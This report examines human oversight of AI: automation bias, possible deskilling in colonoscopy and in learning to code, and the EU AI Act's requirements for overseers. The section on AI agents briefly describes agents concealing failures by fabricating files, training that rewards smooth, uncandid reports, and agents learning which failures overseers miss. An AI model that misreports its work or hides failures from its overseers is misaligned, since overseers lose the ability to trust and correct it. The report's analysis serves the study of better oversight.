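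In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, people rejected its wrong advice more often than Shaw and Nave's first participants did. With one display, they rejected 44% of its wrong advice and 32% of its correct advice. With another, they rejected 35% and 23%. The second display therefore made people defer more often without changing how well they told good advice from bad.

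Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public answering questions outside their work. Professionals may do somewhat better. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors judging teaching decisions were wrong 66% of the time when they saw only the AI's suggested label and it was incorrect, compared with 76% for online participants. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but experts and more self-confident people followed it less.

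### Heavy and light users

Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how much their participants already used AI, so their experiments can't show whether experienced users are more or less willing to say "I don't know". Shaw and Nave compare "AI-Users" with "Independents", but they classified participants only by whether they opened the chat at least twice during the session.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that asked people about their AI use. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice when planning an event, though they did not ask for advice more often. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an AI's influence on people's choices was, if anything, larger among frequent users, but the experiment measured how similar people's choices became and did not count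 their errors.

Neither result shows that using AI makes people more deferential, because people who already trust AI probably use it more. Frequent users may also have learned that AI is usually right about the things they ask about.

People don't always defer more to an AI as they keep using it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the session went on, apparently because they tired of weighing it against their own opinion. They were becoming more independent of the AI but, since its advice was good, not better at judging it. The decline in acceptance was smaller when the AI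 sometimes withheld its advice.

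## What remains of a skill when the AI is switched off

Most experiments so far have tested people who could see an AI's answer. To find out whether AI has weakened a skill, researchers have to test people without it, and few have done this with professionals at work. The best-known study found that experienced doctors in Poland detected fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their clinics started using it. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

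### Nineteen doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

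*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared the doctors' unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. All were diagnostic examinations rather than routine screening. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

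| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, afterwards | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of about half.

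Detection with AI (the bottom row of the table) was 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI would conclude instead that the software raised detection by 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

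### What else changed that winter

Budzyń and colleagues had no centres without AI for comparison, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the drop.

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the free places to patients on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work, rather than the AI, might explain the result.

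The workload explanation is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The count leaves out screening examinations, and the extra patients took places that screening had freed, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. But patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could not fully adjust for this, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

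The fall was also uneven. At the two centres with the highest initial rates, detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. At the other two, it dropped from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. Some of the larger drops may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. The five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, so something specific to a few people or one clinic could have produced much of the result.

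The researchers were fairly confident at first, telling The Hospitalist that a fall at several centres and among most doctors pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In a comment published with the study and quoted by Healthcare in Europe, Omer Ahmad of University College London said the study provided the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

Others accepted the fall but disputed what it meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the study, proposed that it was "skill reallocation", in which people practise the part of a job that a tool reliably does less and attend more to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Demonstrating this attention shift would require finding an improvement elsewhere. The Polish study measured too little of the doctors' other work to show whether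 there was one.

In their reply to correspondents, including van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for clinical trials to test whether the effect was real.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It tracked 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

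| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two did about the same.

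Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. But their study does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. For the less experienced, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so if the adenomas that the Polish doctors missed were mostly small, the same decline could have happened in Norway without showing up.

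The Japanese study counts against the idea that alternating between AI and unaided work causes the damage. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms and followed its doctors for three years. The 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked both with and without AI throughout, much as the Polish doctors did, and their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had high detection rates at the start even seemed to improve.

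Okumura and colleagues propose in *Reply to Henry and East* that these doctors may have learned from the AI and applied what they learned when working without it. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, so the study can't show that AI helped them. One study reported a fall and two reported none, so it remains uncertain whether AI causes any lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy.

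### Learning a library with and without AI

The Polish doctors already knew how to find adenomas. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI keeps people from learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly and had tried AI coding assistants, but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

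The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that prints each second while other functions run. Shen and Tamkin gave a randomly chosen half of them a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone could search the web and was asked to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, they all took a quiz on Trio without AI. It tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the concepts, the skills someone would need to check an AI's code.

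Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The paper itself reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance. However, everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

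The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had more practice at this because they encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for participants with AI. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so to fix them they had to learn what the quiz later asked about.

People with the assistant used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and sorted them into six groups:

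| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
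| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. They also took about as long, so they gained little from the assistant except a different way to learn the same things. The people in the bottom row had the lowest scores and took the longest, even though an observer would have seen them checking their code repeatedly.

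These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared, so the table does not prove that others would learn more by doing the same. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better, which suggests that what people think about matters, not just how long they spend.

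The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would have lasted. Participants received a flat fee and didn't need to know Trio for their jobs. At work, someone who had skipped learning a library might go back and learn it the first time something broke. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in the experiment did, because agents require even less of the person.

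### What Anthropic's engineers said about themselves

People who have used AI at work for longer can describe how they think it has affected them. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier.

Some employees worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision": using Claude may weaken the coding skills needed to supervise it. One was less concerned about being able to work without AI than about being able to use it safely. Another explained that people who track down a difficult bug by hand read a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and gradually learn how the system works. Claude can take them straight to the problem, so they miss the chance to learn this.

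A security engineer gave an example of why this matters for oversight. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest, and only someone experienced would have recognised the danger.

Other employees weren't worried. One said that exploring ideas more quickly had helped them learn faster. Another admitted that their skills were atrophying but said they "could come back if they ever needed to".

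These findings are all self-reported. Anthropic did not test whether anyone had become worse at coding or at reviewing Claude's code, and did not report how many people held each view. The responses were not anonymous, and the respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. People may also fail to notice a decline, just as the programmers in the hidden-defects experiment were confident about code they had misjudged.

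Concern about losing skills is also common in health care. In a survey of American health workers cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing theirs through over-reliance on AI. The survey shows how common the worry is, but not whether it is justified.

### Lost, never learned or not trying

Suppose a programmer who has used AI for a year finds 60 of 100 planted errors without it, while similar colleagues who never used AI find 80. The programmer may have lost a skill, or may never have acquired it. The programmer may also still be able to find 80, but have got used to looking less carefully because AI help is usually available.

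One test after the year is over cannot separate these explanations. A researcher would need to test people before they start using AI, and then test them twice afterwards. The first of the later tests would take place on an ordinary working day without AI. For the second, people would know that they were being tested, and have plenty of time and a strong reason to do well. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

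| Explanation | Before using AI | A year later, ordinary day | A year later, best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Skill never acquired | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Effort withheld | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The researcher would also have to assign people at random to work with or without AI, and give both groups the same tests. Otherwise a harder set of errors or a busy month could look like a loss of skill. In colonoscopy, doctors could watch recorded examinations with known growths, so that everyone had the same ones to find, though this would not test how well they move the camera.

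Budzyń and colleagues had only the first two of these measurements, and the doctors examined different patients each time. The doctors had decades of experience and had clearly acquired the skill, so it would be surprising if they had lost it so quickly. The study includes 734 colonoscopies with AI, about 39 per doctor, although it leaves out screening examinations and the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived.

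If AI caused the fall, reduced effort seems the more likely reason. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. The doctors could see when the software was off, so they can't have been relying on it then, but they may have kept a habit of searching less. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer.

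Shen and Tamkin's result is a better example of a skill never acquired, since no participant knew Trio beforehand. Effort probably played a part too, because several of the participants with AI said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. But they held back that effort when they could have been learning, and trying hard on the quiz could not make up for it.

These tests would also be hard to run outside a laboratory. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

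Even a perfect score without AI would not show that a person still judges independently when using it. A doctor might find every growth with the software off, yet overlook growths that the software fails to mark when it is on.

### Which skills an overseer can do without

People have given up many skills to machines without regret. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive who used to worry that younger surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they don't need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications.

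Some of Anthropic's engineers made a similar argument about programming. Few programmers today manage a computer's memory by hand, because modern languages do it for them. One engineer pointed out the drawback that most programmers no longer understand memory well, but few would go back to doing it by hand.

In both examples, people could let the old skill go because something else now solved the same problems. The same could happen with AI if a second system reliably caught the first one's mistakes. Until then, a person whose job is to catch those mistakes still needs some way of recognising them.

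Overseers may not need the same skills as the people who used to do the work. The accountant in Anthropic's study of Claude Code could catch a mistake in a script without knowing Python. Shen and Tamkin accepted this argument when they designed their quiz. They left out questions about writing code, because AI can correct small slips in syntax, and kept questions about understanding code and finding errors. The people who had worked with AI still scored lower, so in this case they had missed out on the skills an overseer would need.

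Another objection is that unaided performance matters little if the AI is nearly always on. The strongest evidence for this comes from a study of American veterans' hospitals, described in the GI & Hepatology News article *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Researchers randomly chose 42 facilities to receive AI for colonoscopy and compared them with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two changes.

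This comparison avoids the problem that Budzyń and colleagues raised about earlier trials, because doctors at the facilities without AI had no chance to become dependent on it. It also includes colonoscopies at the AI facilities whether or not the doctor had the software on, so any harm to unaided work is already subtracted from the gain. Patients there were probably better off overall, even if some doctors had become worse without the software. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, still considers deskilling an open question. He compared the software to blind-spot indicators, which may make drivers careless in cars without them but may also prevent accidents.

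The AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. In a letter printed beside the one from van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warned that doctors who wait for the AI's marks may stop searching systematically and miss growths it doesn't detect. Doctors need their unaided skill to find those growths even when the software is working normally.

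Practice might restore a skill that has faded. The Norwegian results are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with no skill having been lost, because the researchers never measured a loss. The Polish study did measure one, but it ended while the doctors were still using AI, so nobody knows whether their detection recovered. To show recovery, researchers would have to find a decline in individual people, take the AI away, and test the same people again after they had practised.

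Recovering a skill also takes time, and like Bainbridge's plant operators, an overseer may have to step in suddenly. The engineer who expected to regain fading skills had them once, but a newcomer who has always handed the difficult parts to AI would have to learn them for the first time, perhaps from senior colleagues who are themselves out of practice.

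## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

So far, it has largely been up to employers whether overseers keep the skills they need. The European Union's AI Act will make part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as an employer that uses the system to sort job applications, must assign suitable people to oversee it.

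### What overseers must be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and failures
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
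- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and that reviewers may override the system, but will find it harder to confirm that the reviewers understand it or are aware of their own bias.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

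*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what the law achieves by naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but sets no limit on how biased their decisions may be. Awareness helps only somewhat, since the warning in Vicente and Matute's experiments reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of bias in the workplace. For example, the deployer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case, even if the provider has put a warning on the screen.

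### Two people for each identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match visitors to people on its list of banned fans, and each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 30% of these false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 9% of the false matches (0.3 × 0.3). If the same resemblances fool them both, they will confirm the same 30%, and the second reviewer will catch none of the first reviewer's mistakes. The true figure is probably between 9% and 30%, because both reviewers start from the same suggestion. Having them work separately stops one from copying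 the other, but both can still follow the system.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Article 26 offers some protection in police work. Officers may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, such as from recorded footage.

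### The deployer's duties and when they begin

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources.

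None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for hiring software and similar systems, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed that date.

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
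| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* both give these dates. An employer whose reviewers approve everything in December 2026 therefore breaches neither article, but may breach other laws, such as those on data protection.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and formally published, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

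### Guidance so far

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on what providers and deployers must do. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the draft, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve the software's choices.

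Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published more practical but non-binding advice. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people are overconfident in it. In one example, a system for managing insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could lead to a real mistake.

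For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions to check. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands under this arrangement. An official deciding on a family's welfare payment has more information to judge by than a programmer looking at a one-line command, but the advice still depends on people continuing to read what they approve.

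The draft European standard on human oversight may eventually matter more than either document. The German standards body DIN published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers, reviewing who is assigned to oversight, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent. An international draft, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), also offers guidance on human oversight.

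### Competence on the day of assignment

A deployer naturally judges a reviewer's competence when it assigns them to the work. It can look at qualifications, provide a training course and perhaps set a test. But the way the reviewer works may change over the following months.

Article 26 can be read as a continuing duty, since an overseer who loses the necessary competence no longer meets its requirement. But it does not tell deployers to retest overseers. Its monitoring duty covers the AI system, not the people who check it, so a deployer could report every malfunction it noticed without measuring whether its reviewers were missing more of them.

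The evidence that overseers get worse over months is still limited, because the colonoscopy studies disagree and the GitHub reviewers may have been approving better code. Overseers may also get better as they learn where a system tends to fail. A deployer that judges competence only once will not find out which has happened.

A software update can also outdate what reviewers have learned about the system's mistakes, and AESIA advises deployers to pay special attention to training and evaluation when a new version arrives.

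### From 12% overrides to 2%

Suppose an employer uses an AI system that recommends whether to interview or reject each applicant, and human reviewers make the final decision. Out of 1,000 applications a month, the reviewers override the system's recommendation on 120 in the first month and 20 in the twelfth.

The override rate combines justified and unjustified overrides. As before, *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override. Then

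override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A fall could come from any of the three. The table gives three invented explanations for the twelfth month, all with the same override rate:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | First month | Twelfth month: better system | Twelfth month: weaker review | Twelfth month: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 30 | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 100 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
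| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 12% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% | 9% | 15% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 120 | 20 | 184 | 90 |

If only the system has improved, the reviewers catch errors as well as before, and applicants are much better off. If only the review has weakened, wrong decisions rise from 120 to 184. The last column is the easiest to misread, because applicants get fewer wrong decisions than in the first month even though the reviewers now catch 15% of the system's errors instead of 50%. The employer may therefore be satisfied, but if a later update made the system worse, the reviewers would offer little protection.

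To tell these explanations apart, the employer needs a record of each recommendation, the reviewer's final decision and the version of the system. AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposal and what the person did. The employer also needs an independent judgement of which recommendations were wrong. Someone who has seen neither the recommendation nor the reviewer's decision could reassess a random sample of applications against the employer's own written job requirements. Later job performance is not enough, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

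The sample must include recommendations that reviewers accepted, because the missed errors are among them. In 100 accepted recommendations from the twelfth month, the checker would expect to find one or two errors if only the system had improved, about 19 if only the review had weakened, and about nine if both had happened. Nine is close to the 11 expected in the first month, so the employer also has to check the overridden recommendations to calculate what share of all the errors reviewers caught.

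A rougher check needs less information. Reviewers cannot have caught more errors than they made overrides, so

catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate

If an outside audit finds that a system is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers override 2% of its recommendations, then the reviewers are catching at most 20% of its errors. An inspector could work this out without knowing whether any particular override was justified. But a minimum override rate would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

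Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. An employer that kept them for only six months would have deleted the first month's logs before it could make the comparison. It could instead check a sample each month and keep only the counts, which would also reduce how much of the applicants' personal data it stores.

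### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, argued in 2022 that laws of this kind require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide. Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and found that they also made it easier to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person would supposedly catch the mistakes. This created a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability when something went wrong.

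Green proposed making institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's more recent comment to the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

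Much of the evidence since 2022 supports Green's first point, but "cannot" is too strong. People caught about half of the silent defects in the second round of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and human fact-checkers improved on Google DeepMind's AI when they judged the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Oversight can work when people have time, relevant knowledge and evidence from outside the AI's answer. Green's criticism applies to a law that requires a human reviewer but doesn't ensure these conditions.

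The second point applies less to the AI Act than it would to a law that relied on human review alone. Providers must also meet requirements on risk management, data and accuracy, and adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from them. But Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. This leaves overseers responsible for the problems that engineers could not solve, much like the operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described.

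Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the Act at least specifies who is responsible for what. If a hiring system rejects qualified applicants for a year, the provider must answer for its design and instructions, and the employer for its choice of reviewers and its support for them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that whether people followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. This could encourage employers to blame the reviewer who clicked "approve". But Article 26 places the duty on the deployer, and an employer that gave reviewers 20 seconds per application would struggle to show that it had supported them.

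Making the duties testable would also bring them closer to what Green wants. An employer could repeat AESIA's forced-error test after six or 12 months and compare the results with those from the first day. Reviewers may try harder when they know they are being tested, so the employer would still need the monthly sample of real decisions.

Article 26 does not explicitly require either check. DIN describes the draft standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which usually means providers rather than employers. But a provider could list repeated tests of reviewers as an oversight measure in its instructions, and Article 26 would then require the employer to carry them out.

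## Proposals for keeping overseers' judgement independent

Employers that want to do more than the AI Act requires have many proposals to choose from, but researchers have tested few of them on people who supervise AI agents. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi collect more than 20 proposals in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026. They argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it.

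### How supervising an agent could weaken the supervisor

The argument begins with the workload of someone using an agent, who must finish their own task while also approving the agent's actions, judging whether they are safe and foreseeing their consequences. To do this properly, they would have to follow the agent's plan, reasoning and tool use, which arrive faster than anyone can read. People therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. They then do less of the work themselves, get less practice at weighing evidence and lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes errors harder to spot and further shortcuts more tempting.

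Some of these steps have better evidence than others. Approval fatigue has some experimental support, but the colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That is weak support for their claim, because a person may work less hard with a tool and still be able to do the task without it.

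### When careless approvals become training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also fear a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If they treat a tired user's quick approval as a sign of good work, training may reward whatever made approval easy, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, 20 of them with a defect. It can write candid reports that mention its doubts, or smooth ones that don't. Careful reviewers check the work itself and approve the 80 tasks without defects, whichever kind of report they get. Tired reviewers go by the report, and approve 85 tasks if the reports are candid and 98 if they are smooth. Training on the careful reviewers' approvals would favour neither style, but training on the tired reviewers' approvals would favour smooth reports,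 even if nobody intended it and although the work is no better.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve more readily as they tire or get used to an agent | Some, from the permission-prompt experiment and the GitHub reviewers, though other explanations are possible |
| Developers train agents on these approvals | Developers do train on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that routine approvals are part of it |
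| Training then favours output that is easy to approve | Indirect: people prefer and trust AI models that flatter them |
| Such output makes people less likely to catch errors | Some, from experiments on AI explanations |

No one has observed the whole loop, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and see this as a reason not to count on human feedback to correct problems. But training on AI feedback could also weaken the loop, since people's careless approvals can't affect an agent that isn't trained on them.

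They raise a related risk, that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but they give no example of an agent going further and hiding a failure where it predicts a particular person won't look.

A developer could guard against the loop by having fresh reviewers recheck a sample of approvals before using any for training. If they found many defects in the approved work, the approvals would be a poor guide to quality.

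### Why explanations can help errors through

An AI's explanations may make its wrong answers more convincing as well as its right ones, because a language model can write a plausible case for either. Explanations may therefore not make mistakes easier to catch, although many people expect them to.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than predictions alone, but no kind of explanation made them significantly more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, people's reliance on wrong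 predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. As with the assistants that Shi and colleagues tested, people can catch a smaller share of the AI's errors even when their average accuracy stays the same.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment on professional judgements. In it, 228 people screened 48 real projects entered in a health competition run by MIT Solve. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with both recommendations and reasons. On subjective criteria, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when its recommendations came with reasons. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference, perhaps because people could check these criteria against the entry itself. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

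The two versions of the study differ on whether the AI helped overall. The conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people screened better with AI recommendations than without AI, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Adding reasons did not improve decisions in either version, though it made people more compliant. According to Wright, people who saw the reasons also rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced.

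Questioning the AI may not help either. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they tried to check its answers within the conversation, it responded with more persuasion. Checking the figures in the clothing company's accounts would at least have given them evidence from a source other than GPT-4.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact clause of a contract may reduce over-reliance, but a paragraph on why the contract is sound probably won't, because the reader still has to find the clause.

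### Recording a view first

A simple safeguard is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a detailed version for accountants. The software would hide the AI's answer until the accountant had recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100%. The proposal leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make accountants cling to a wrong first answer.

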